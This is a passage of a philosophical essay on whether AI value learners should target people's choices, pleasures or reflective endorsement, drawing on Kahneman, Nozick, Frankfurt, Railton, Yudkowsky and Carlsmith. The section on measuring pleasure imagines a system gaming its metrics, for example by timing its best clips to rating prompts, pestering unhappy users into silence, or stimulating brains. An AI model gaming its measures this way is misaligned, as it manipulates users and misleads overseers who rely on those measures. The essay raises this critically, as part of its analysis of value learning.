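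Hedonism about well-being explains why the gasp matters. On this view, only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, and health, money or success do so only by changing how the person feels. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known advocate, wrote in 1789 that pleasure and pain are our "sovereign masters". He meant both that they show us what we ought to do and that they determine what we do. The dopamine experiments count against the second claim but not the first, because they show animals working harder for rewards they like no more than before. A designer who accepts only the first claim has a reason to measure pleasure directly, because people's choices may not reveal which option they would enjoy most.

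A hedonist can also say which of a person's conflicting choices to discard, a question Bernheim and Rangel left open. For the hedonist, the pull toward something has malfunctioned when it is stronger than the resulting pleasure warrants. If the scroller finds the late clips dull, a value learner should therefore discard the midnight choices and keep the early-evening ones, but it should do the reverse if the scroller greatly enjoys them.

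Economists once understood utility as Bentham did, but they abandoned that view for two reasons. They came to believe that nobody could measure pleasure, and that nobody needed to, because rational people who wanted pleasure would choose whatever gave them most of it. The amnesiac is a counterexample to the second reason. Kahneman and colleagues answer the first by comparing pleasure with loudness and warmth, which are just as private. People's reports of all three vary with the physical stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from one person to the next. Pleasure also has a natural zero, the state of feeling neither good nor bad, which gives some basis for comparing different people.

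Choice data can show that a shopper prefers tea to coffee more strongly than white bread to brown, but they give no basis for judging whether tea means more to this shopper than to the next one. A system dividing a limited supply of tea between them would need that comparison. A study at a Toronto hospital offers some evidence that people share a scale of discomfort. An observer rated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The average of the observer's worst and last ratings for each patient correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. A correlation that high would be unlikely if patients used the scale in very different ways, though it leaves about half the variation unexplained.

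Kahneman and his co-authors apply their analysis only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant standard, and they say that this does not cover all human outcomes. A hedonist designer, who believes that only pleasure matters, would apply the analysis to all of them.

### Adding up the moments

Pleasure lasts for a moment, but a learner has to compare evenings and careers. Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person feels at one moment, and derive a rule for adding it up from three axioms:

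- Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode does not change the episode's total utility.
- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Given some technical conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the ranking of episodes follows an integral over time:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

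Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. v is needed because a rating scale may only rank moments, so that a pain of 8 is worse than a pain of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. If differences on the scale are also meaningful, so that raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which is better, then v is unnecessary and total utility is the area under the curve of instant utility. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would draw this curve.

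Under the third axiom, which is the most demanding, a stretch of time contributes the same amount whatever comes before or after it. The axiom applies to feelings rather than activities, so it is compatible with an afternoon with a book being more appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. If the tennis makes the reading more enjoyable, the afternoon's instant utility is already higher.

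A harder objection is that the rule ignores the order of experiences. A life that goes from misery to joy gets the same total as one with the same moments in reverse, and many people would say the first is better. The paper defends this neutrality on the ground that total utility, unlike a decision, is not evaluated from any particular date. One advantage of neutrality is that the rule does not favour brief pleasures that cause long-term harm merely because the pleasures come first.

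### Choosing by memory

People do not seem to add up their own experiences in this way. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, done with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds at 14°C and continued for another 30 while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to about 15°C without telling them. Those extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students. Half the students did the long trial first. All then chose which trial to repeat.

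Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a replication. This was a mistake by the hedonist's standard, because it did not minimise pain. By the first axiom, adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial would not have changed its total, and by the second, making those seconds unpleasant cannot improve it. The argument does not need the controversial third axiom.

The students' choices fit a different rule, that people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last. The students turned a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, the average rating was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. Their peak-end average was about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, and 17 of them chose the long trial. But the extra half-minute increased their total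 discomfort, by about 190 point-seconds if their ratings fell steadily. The other 11 students felt little or no relief and split almost evenly, as the rule predicts.

The researchers think students chose the long trial because they remembered it as less unpleasant, and doubt that anyone wanted the extra pain. They do not believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have asked for 30 more. On average, the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but they did not use that knowledge when choosing. In hypothetical versions, people who saw the two patterns of pain side by side almost always picked the shorter one.

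The experiment was small and covered only brief pain, but the pattern has held up well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, and essentially no effect of duration. The average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. Memories may therefore represent the typical intensity of an experience fairly well, but its duration much less well. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 1,889 people's in-the-moment reports from everyday life with their later judgements. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on those judgements, but the size of that influence depended on how the researchers worded the later question.

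The designer of a learner that targets pleasure must therefore choose between momentary and remembered pleasure. Suppose the scroller's enjoyment is +4 on some scale for the first 30 minutes and −1 for the next 150. The total is 120 − 150 = −30, which is worse than a neutral evening. If the last clip is as good as the early ones, the peak-end average is still +4. A learner targeting momentary pleasure would have ended the session after 30 minutes, while one targeting remembered pleasure would look for a good last clip.

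For a hedonist, the pleasure of each moment is a better target than remembered pleasure, which is a convenient but unreliable measure of it. Memories still matter, because people live with them for years and they affect whether people go back to the doctor. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped this would make them more willing to have another if they needed it. But a learner that adds up moments can count such benefits too. It would include the pleasure of telling stories about a safari and the suffering avoided when a second examination prevents illness.

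The harder problem is deciding which of a person's preferences the learner should treat as authoritative. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain in exchange for a better memory, yet most people who have tried an experience with and without the extra pain would probably choose the longer, more painful version again. Kahneman and colleagues say that the question of which preference is authoritative may have no straightforward answer.

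### Feelings attached to ideas

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) makes the most direct proposal to build "liking" into a value learner. It borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. A state's reward is what the system receives there immediately, and its value is the total reward the system can expect from that point on. Sotala suggests that the human brain stores estimates of value partly as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. For example, someone who was assaulted on a particular street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. The fear can spread to whatever leads to that street, much as a reinforcement learner passes value back from one state to the states before it.

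Sotala's learner would first find out what rewards a person, from food to moral approval. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living with it. This could cover cases that a record of choices leaves out, such as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion.

People can "want" what they do not "like", so affect may not contain everything the brain uses to guide behaviour. Sotala still focuses on "liking" because his intuition is that the values that truly matter to us involve it, whereas "wanting" alone may be closer to "undesired compulsions". He stresses that this is "only a preliminary conjecture". He cites evidence that teenagers' feelings about mental images of risky behaviour predicted how far they engaged in it, and that adults' feelings about nuclear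 power predicted whether they supported it. These findings suggest that affect guides people, but they do not test his conjecture or show that a learner should target affect when it conflicts with something else.

Sotala's target is also wider than enjoyment. The woman who visits her dying aunt may hate every hour at the bedside but feel much worse about the idea of staying away, and the map would record that. On his account, concepts can keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. But people form many of these feelings from remembered experiences, so the map would probably repeat the errors in those memories. For example, a map of the cold-water students' feelings would presumably show a preference for the long trial.

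### Pleasure as an early estimate

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives a reason to doubt that even the brain treats "liking" as a final measure of value. An animal learns what a meal was worth to its body only after digesting it, and by then it has done many other things. An early guess would help it learn faster, and Dayan proposes that the pleasure of a sweet taste is that guess.

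In the standard learning rule, an animal moving from one state to the next compares what it gets with what it expected:

error = reward + V(next) − V(now)

V is the learned value of a state, and the animal raises or lowers V(now) by a fraction of the error. Dayan represents "liking" by adding the change in a second quantity, φ:

error = reward + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Tasting a very sweet food with no nutritional value raises φ from 0 to 2, which adds 2 to the error. When digestion is over, φ drops back to 0, which subtracts 2. The two changes cancel, and Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that digestion has to repay. "Liking" therefore affects how fast the animal learns but not what it learns in the end.

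In a simulation with three flavours, a sweet food with no nutritional value gained value quickly and then fell to zero. A nutritious food that wasn't sweet rose slowly to the highest value, and a food whose sweetness matched its nutrition reached its correct value quickly. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment, so these results are predictions. They get some support from the finding that a calorie-free sweetener releases as much dopamine as sugar in part of the striatum, as expected if the brain first estimates a food's value from its taste.

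If Dayan is right, pleasure is evidence about value rather than value itself. A learner that maximised "liking" would give people things that, like artificial sweetener, are pleasant without the benefit that pleasure normally signals. It would also count every pleasure as a net gain, although in Dayan's account the pleasure is offset later. The account also complicates Sotala's reason for distrusting "wanting". In Dayan's model, "wanting" comes to reflect what a food does for the body, so an animal that "wants" a food more than it "likes" it may have learned that the food is nourishing.

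In Dayan's model, however, long-run worth is nutrition, or more generally whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A hedonist can reasonably reply that explaining why evolution gave us pleasure does not show that pleasure matters only as a sign of those things. Someone with no reason to care about the calories in a dessert can still care about how it tastes. And when an animal learns that a food lacks nutrition, its attraction to the food changes much more than its pleasure in the taste, so the pleasure often remains. Dayan's account is therefore a strong reason against using "liking" to predict what is good for someone in other respects, but a much weaker reason against the view that pleasure is good in itself.

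### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick tested that view in 1974 with a thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you chose, such as that of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. The machine would never break down, and you would not know you were in it. Nozick asked whether you would plug in. In his later version, you would stay for life. If only pleasure mattered to how well your life went, you should accept.

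Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 respondents preferred reality, as did 71 per cent of respondents to a shorter version of the scenario in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018). This preference does not prove that reality is good for people, just as a widespread love of money does not prove that everyone should be rich. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is valuable.

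People may refuse the machine for other reasons. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's test gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as a worry that the machine might fail. Felipe De Brigard proposed that people are reluctant to leave the life they have, and reversed the scenario to test this. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a simulation and asks if you would like to leave. When told that their real life would be worse, only 3 of 24 respondents chose to leave. In another version, life outside would be about as pleasant but nothing like the one they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith put a similar case to a broader sample, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

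These results weaken the claim that people care a great deal about reality for its own sake, but they don't show that people care only about pleasure. Someone who prefers a familiar life to an equally pleasant unfamiliar one cares about something besides how pleasant life is. Smith suggested that people want to keep their relationships, which *Experience machine experiments* describes as a possibly rational concern for one's own good. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as another influence.

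Weijers tried to remove the distortions by asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris, in a scenario where neither option would simply continue his present life. In an early version, Boris would still make his own decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students recommended it. Weijers later changed the scenario so that Boris would only feel as if he made his own decisions. Weijers concluded that a fair test gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. That seems right about well-being.

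The case for targeting enjoyment doesn't give a value learner permission to plug people into Nozick's experience machine. People who refuse have said what they want done with their own lives, and a learner that targeted their pleasure would treat the refusal as an obstacle. Direct brain stimulation is a starker case, because Nozick's machine at least gives people the experience of a varied life. A powerful system that maximized "liking" might stimulate people's hedonic hotspots, as opioid injections do in rats, without giving them even the experience of writing a poem or making friends. The recorded cases of human brain stimulation don't show how good that would feel, since the patients may have felt little pleasure, but a hedonist has to accept that if it felt good enough, it would be the best life available.

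Sotala would have the learner apply a person's values to its own plans, so that it may not rewrite their brain if they would not approve. This safeguard is sensible, but it puts how people feel about a plan now ahead of how much they would enjoy the result, and so gives up on maximising pleasure.

### How often people choose what they expect to enjoy

Thought experiments about machines may exaggerate how often pleasure and choice conflict. In a 2012 study, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people about more ordinary decisions, such as whether to take a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night or one that paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Respondents said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, and the two answers matched about 83 per cent of the time.

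The mismatches were systematic. Respondents' predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain what they chose, even after the economists took expected happiness into account. A hedonist can't dismiss all these choices as errors of prediction or memory, because the respondents expected to be less happy with what they chose. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the study did not measure how happy anyone turned out to be. The results suggest that a learner targeting expected happiness would usually make the same choice as the person it served, but would tend to go wrong when something else the person cared about was at stake.

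### Measuring pleasure, and gaming the measures

Researchers can measure feelings as they happen through experience sampling, in which a beeper or phone prompts people at intervals to record how they feel, or by using cameras to code facial expressions continuously. When only memories are available, Kahneman and colleagues recommend asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, since people often know the duration but leave it out of their overall judgement.

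Researchers can also reduce the influence of what people think they ought to say. Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro (2019), in *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, describe a study of people who had long used both heroin and cocaine. To keep shame about addiction from affecting the answers, the researchers replaced words with a diagram of emoticons, and participants picked the quadrant that matched how pleasant and how energised they had felt on each drug. Participants found heroin more pleasant at home and cocaine more pleasant elsewhere. In some settings, nearly two thirds recalled cocaine they had willingly taken as mainly unpleasant. Rats that had learned to take both drugs showed the same effect of setting in their high-pitched calls, which are associated with play, food and sex. A learner that gave each drug a single pleasure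 score would miss the effect of setting.

All these methods were designed for researchers who want an accurate answer, but a learner rewarded according to a measurement has an incentive to raise it by any means that works. A video app could show its best clips just before each prompt, or annoy its unhappiest users until they stopped responding. It could raise a clip's rating by putting three tedious ones before it. If a camera scored smiles, slapstick would score higher than a film that absorbed people but left their faces still. An app that asked for a rating at the end of the evening could do what the colonoscopy trial did, and keep people longer than was good for them but finish gently.

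Using several measures would expose some of these tricks, because a trick that raises smiles may not raise ratings. It would not help with the electrode. If a system stimulated someone's brain to produce bliss, that person might smile, give top ratings at every prompt and remember the experience fondly, and all these measurements would be accurate.

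## The case for targeting what people endorse on reflection

The person with the electrode might have refused it in horror the day before the operation. A designer who thinks that refusal should have been decisive is treating reflective endorsement as the target.

A large advantage of targeting endorsement over wanting or liking is that the person supplies the reason for discounting a choice. Bernheim and Rangel found nothing in people's choices that shows which ones to discard, and a hedonist decides using a theory of the good life that the person may reject. The midnight swipes count for less because the scroller, on reflection, believes they should.

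If the target is what people endorse on reflection, they can also be mistaken about what they want, even if values don't exist independently of anyone's attitudes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot that feels nothing. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he found out, so he is wrong by his own standards. Carlsmith notes that people already reason this way when they ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or weren't so angry.

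### Three definitions

Philosophers disagree about what people have to know or imagine before their approval counts. Three definitions matter most here:

- On Harry Frankfurt's account, from 1971, people identify with a desire if they want it to be the one that moves them to act.
- David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first published in 1989, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He takes valuing to be desiring to desire, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question.
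- On Peter Railton's account, from 1986, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want it.

Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A therapist who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. His wish to feel the craving is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a creature without any second-order volitions, such as an animal or a small child, a wanton. He was explaining free will, not proposing a theory of what is good for people. He also accepts that someone can form a second-order volition on a whim, so his definition requires people to take sides among their desires but not to think hard about it.

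Lewis sets a stricter test, on which something is a value if people would desire to desire it after vividly imagining what it would be like for it to come about. This makes value depend on human psychology, but people can still be wrong about it, since nobody has fully imagined everything they have opinions on. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would.

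Railton built on Richard Brandt, who proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Railton saw that what informed people want for themselves may not suit the uninformed. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but a tourist does. He therefore asks what a person's informed self would want for their actual self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

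The definitions can give three different answers about one person. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She now wants to act on her wish to paint, so on Frankfurt's definition she endorses painting. If she vividly imagined both lives, including the weeks alone in a studio and the afternoon when a client she has defended walks free, she might find that she wants to want the law after all, and that she hated her parents' choosing it rather than the law itself. On Lewis's definition she would then value staying. Her fully informed self would know this too, but also that she will never believe it until she has tried painting, and that she will resent every further year at the firm. It might therefore want her to want a year's leave, though it would not want that year for itself, because it already knows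 how the year would end.

A value learner would help the lawyer resign, stay or arrange a sabbatical, depending on which definition its designer chose. Even under the simplest of the three definitions, there may be no existing preference for the learner to find. Brown suggests that the lawyer's frustration might have arisen only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself in the job, and cites psychological work on preferences that people construct when asked about them.

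### How endorsement became a goal for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a version of this target in 2004. He worried about what a very powerful system would do with people's requests. Suppose Fred has to choose between two boxes and asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave him box A would follow Fred's decision while frustrating what Yudkowsky called Fred's volition.

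Yudkowsky extended the idea from Fred to everyone. He proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and "were more the people we wished we were". The first condition resembles Brandt's and Railton's. The last resembles Frankfurt's, since it would strengthen the desires people want to have and weaken the ones they don't. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and holds back where they conflict or where it can't predict them. Yudkowsky also thought that stopping the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act.

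Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compared the possible targets more systematically in 2020. An AI that follows instructions literally could, as in the story of King Midas, give people what they asked for instead of what they meant. Following their intentions avoids this problem, but people sometimes intend harm. A fast system will also often have to act before anyone has formed an intention. Revealed preferences include preferences for things that hurt the chooser or somebody else. Gabriel argues that using the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well corrects for ignorance but not malice, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. An AI that served people's objective interests would avoid helping them to harm themselves, but stealing can be in a person's interest, and that doesn't entitle them to steal. He therefore concludes that AI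 should follow moral values.

People disagree about those values, and Gabriel thinks building one moral theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it, even if the theory were true. He looks for principles that people with different values could each endorse for their own reasons, which the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. The existing international agreement on human rights is one possible source. Designers could also ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, or combine people's actual views through a fair voting procedure.

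Gabriel is concerned with people's endorsement of rules for AI, rather than of their own desires and aims, which are the concern of Frankfurt, Lewis and Railton. For example, a monk and a hedonist could both endorse a rule that apps must honour the limits their users set, though they would disagree about whether scrolling is a good way to spend an evening. Such a rule would help the scroller who has set a limit. But a learner could not work out from it what the scroller should be doing at midnight, so a designer who adopted it would still need a target.

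The systems that now choose what people watch measure something much cruder. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for how a social media platform scores a post for a given user:

score = Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − penalties

Pr is the predicted probability of each reaction, and the penalties apply to likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. A one-in-ten chance that the user will share a post adds as much to its score as certainty that they will like it. The formula has no term for whether users will be glad they saw the post, so a clip that a user watches to the end and then regrets scores as well as one they would defend the next morning. Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate their users' second-order desires by relying on signals like these.

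### Where a second-order desire gets its authority

Suppose the scroller wants the desire for sleep to win. One can ask whether they want that second-order desire, then whether they want to want it, and so on without end. Frankfurt joked that common sense and fatigue usually stop people from going on like this, but he thought the series could also end for a good reason, when someone commits decisively to a desire and thereby decides that no further question about it remains.

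In 1975 Gary Watson objected that this way of ending the series is arbitrary. A second-order desire is still a desire, so bringing it into a conflict just adds another competing desire. Someone could also be a wanton about their second-order desires, indifferent to which of them prevails. A value learner might infer that the scroller has a strong desire for the next clip and a much weaker desire not to have that desire. It is unclear why the learner should favor the weaker desire just because it is about the stronger one.

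Frankfurt later compared such a person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once they are confident that checking again would give the same result. This suggests that a learner could test whether people's answers change when they think again. But agreement between checks of a sum is reassuring because the sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it. A fanatic's approval of their own fanaticism might be just as stable.

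Watson's own solution is more convincing. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet place no value on doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. People's values are roughly the principles and aims that they would say make for a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. These judgements are mostly about what to do. The lawyer asks herself whether painting is worth doing, and because she concludes that it is, she wants her wish to paint to guide what she does. A second-order desire therefore gets its authority from a judgement of worth. People can reject any one of these judgements because of others they hold, but someone who rejected all of them at once would have no basis for judging anything.

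On this account, a learner does better to ask people "Is this worth doing?" than "Do you want to want this?" It also matters when the learner asks, since Watson warns that a desire can colour people's judgement while it lasts. The scroller may say at six o'clock that one more clip isn't worth it, sincerely say at midnight that it is, and deny it again at breakfast. An answer may also reflect upbringing more than judgement. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked can feel guilty at the thought of leaving a marriage even though they see no reason to stay in it.

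### Whether one self could compare all lives

Lewis's and Railton's definitions depend on what people would want if they knew or had imagined more, and critics doubt that anyone could know or imagine enough. To rank every life open to her, the lawyer's ideal self would have to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single mind could do this. For example, the experience of living an Amish life may include not knowing what other lives offer, and someone who remembered other lives could not experience that ignorance. The ideal self might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who had done this would be a reliable judge. The ideal self might also regard ordinary human life much as we regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be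 better off dead.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how a life seems to someone depends on their character. A person reserved enough to appreciate a quiet life may be unable to see the appeal of a life on the stage. If the lawyer's ideal self keeps her temperament, it will misjudge some of the lives she could lead, but if its temperament is different, it is hard to see why its preferences should have any authority over her.

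These objections are serious for a theory that promises to identify the best life for each person, but a defender can make a more modest claim. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealised desires have overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles. One modest role is to make sure that people are reacting to an option as it really is, which requires the facts about that option and perhaps two or three alternatives. The lawyer can learn that the painters she admires spend half the week on invoices and grant applications without comparing all human lives. A learner could tell her this and still leave the final comparison to her. This would be enough for an assistant helping someone change jobs, though not for a system like Yudkowsky's, which would have to predict what everyone would want after changes far larger than anyone has undergone.

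### Choosing how to reflect

Even limited reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns about this effect has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the book. They would call the change brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say the book had shown them the truth.

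Full information could make the problem worse. Carlsmith imagines a possible version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a world of tiny machines bouncing light between them to a world full of happy puppies. When Carlsmith asks why, this other self can only offer an analogy with abstract jazz. The other self may have discovered something precious that Carlsmith is too limited to understand, or may have stopped caring about anything Carlsmith cares about.

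An AI with an explicit utility function would not face this difficulty. Its designers could add to its knowledge while keeping the function fixed, and could then check that its goals were the same as before. Carlsmith thinks that human values are too tangled for that. Reflection is supposed to turn the tangle into something coherent, so there is no finished set of values against which to check the result. He looks for some other way to pick out the right procedure, and finds problems with each:

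| What picks the procedure | Carlsmith's difficulty |
|---|---|
| The facts | Facts do not determine how to weigh intuition against simplicity, or whether people judge better when calm than when excited |
| The person's present views about how to reflect | People have conflicting views about this too, and may favour a procedure that locks in their prejudices |
| The views they would hold after reflecting | Almost any procedure passes, since someone it had turned into a lover of paperclips would approve of the change |

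Yudkowsky relies on people's present views when he says the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we wish it to. Carlsmith objects that this gives people's views about procedure special authority over everything else they care about. If someone's favoured method of reflection would make them stop loving their friends, they might reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the method.

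The best reply is that the procedures may agree on enough to be useful. Carlsmith accepts that they might all converge, and that if they don't, nearly all of them could still share some conclusions. He is confident, for instance, that none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to use his resources to torture cats. He also thinks it reasonable to defer to a series of small improvements in which each self approves the next. A learner could then be fairly confident about the scroller, because rested, unhurried and better-informed versions of them would presumably all favour sleep. It could be much less confident about the lawyer, whose answer changed with each definition.

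Carlsmith thinks that when procedures disagree, people have to choose which to trust, and that this choice partly creates their values. This advice is sensible for the lawyer but awkward for anyone designing a system to serve her. If the system chooses the procedure, it makes a choice that was supposed to be hers. If it also decides what she reads while she reflects, it may produce the approval it then records. If it waits for her to choose, it has no target until then on the questions she has not settled.

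### Huckleberry Finn

Reflection can also lead to a clear answer that is worse than the desire it condemns. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a boy from a slaveholding town who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck sincerely believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn him in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim, then reproaches himself for being weak.

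Jonathan Bennett made Huck Finn's case famous among philosophers in 1974. He read it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy was the better guide. He contrasted Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who, on Bennett's reading, felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it to follow his principles. Bennett concluded that people can use sympathy to check their principles, but that they shouldn't always follow it, because it can also be wrong.

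Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that he has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together, though he has never put this into words, and that this is why he lies to the men. He therefore acts for a good reason even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Arpaly also gives an example outside morality. Emily is convinced that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and sad as the programme goes on. Chemistry is the wrong career for her, and her moods are responding to evidence that her considered judgement has missed. If she quits on what she takes to be a lazy impulse, she may be acting more rationally than if she stayed. A learner that targeted considered judgement would help Emily finish her doctorate and help Huck report Jim.

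A defender of endorsement can answer that Huck had not reflected enough, and that he would have endorsed helping Jim if he had vividly imagined what slavery meant to Jim. Something close to this happens later in the novel. Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels cleansed of sin. Then he remembers their time on the river and Jim's kindness to him. He tears up the letter and says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell". The memories change what Huck wants to do, and arguably which of his desires he wants to win, but he still thinks that helping Jim is wicked. He may now endorse helping Jim by Frankfurt's definition, but he does not by Watson's, because his stated principles have not changed.

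A theory could avoid this result by putting better principles into the ideal conditions. Michael Smith (1989) suggests that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that being able to relieve someone's pain counts in favour of doing so. If that principle is valid and Huck had reasoned by it, he would have seen something good in helping Jim and wanted to help him. But Huck would then be judged by a principle that his considered morality left out, at least where Jim was concerned. Smith allows that reason may require no such principles, in which case nothing would be right in the sense he defines. A designer who took this approach would have to decide which principles reason requires, and would lose the advantage of judging people by their own standards.

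The cases of Huck and Emily show that it is risky to treat a desire as noise whenever it conflicts with considered judgement. If Emily's low mood lasts for months and gets worse when her work is going well, it is evidence about whether chemistry suits her. A learner could point this out to her without deciding for her whether it does.

### Approving without wanting or liking

Approval can also be too easy to give. In 2011, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed adding "approving" to "wanting" and "liking" as a third state distinct from both. He observed that people often approve of activities they neither want to do nor enjoy. Someone might believe wholeheartedly in going to the gym, feel a pang whenever the subject comes up, and never go. Alexander suggested that approval is a weak motive that can get people to do things that take little effort, such as saying they should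 exercise, but seldom gets them to exercise.

People who defend endorsement as a target expect gaps of this kind. Watson's theory is about people whose values fail to move them, and the gym may be another example. But Watson also thought that a value must have some influence on behaviour. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act on it, even in favourable circumstances, that would be evidence that they did not hold it. On a less charitable interpretation, approval of the gym is self-presentation. Saying that one should exercise or read more serious books takes no effort and makes a good impression on other people and on oneself.

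The two explanations make somewhat different predictions. If people approve of exercise because they value it, they should say the same in an anonymous survey as they do to their doctor, and some of them should start going when a gym opens next door. If they are managing an impression, their answers should vary with the audience, and making exercise easier should have less effect on whether they do it. What people give up for something they approve of is also evidence of whether they value it. The woman who visits her aunt gives up her only free weekend, while the scroller who sets a midnight limit at six in the evening gives up very little, especially if one tap overrides it. None of this is decisive, since people also want to impress themselves, and some will pay for a year's gym membership to feel like the sort of person who has one.

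Most approval is probably a mixture of the two, in proportions that vary by subject. A learner that took all of it at face value might fill people's evenings with documentaries and exercise classes that they approve of but dread. A learner that ignored approval unless people acted on it would again be judging by behaviour, and would dismiss the values of anyone too tired, poor or addicted to live by them.

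## The case for combining the three, or for none of them

Choice, enjoyment and approval each fail in some cases when used as the only target, so a designer might have the learner track all three. Someone's dread of an exercise class would then count alongside their approval of it. Some AI safety researchers have sketched such a scheme, using Scott Alexander's distinction between wanting, liking and approving. Their learner would infer three reward functions over the same outcomes and combine them into one.

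They define liking as experienced pleasure and wanting as incentive salience. Approving covers what people think they should do, including what fits their image of themselves. The researchers found an example for every combination of positive and negative:

| Liking | "Wanting" | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Experiencing love |
| + | + | − | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Many hobbies |
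| + | − | − | Eating foie gras |
| − | + | + | Running, just before the runner's high |
| − | + | − | Taking a drug one no longer enjoys |
| − | − | + | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture |

They conclude that the three are independent. The examples show that knowing two of the signs doesn't tell you the third, but the three can still influence one another. For instance, people may enjoy an activity more because they approve of it.

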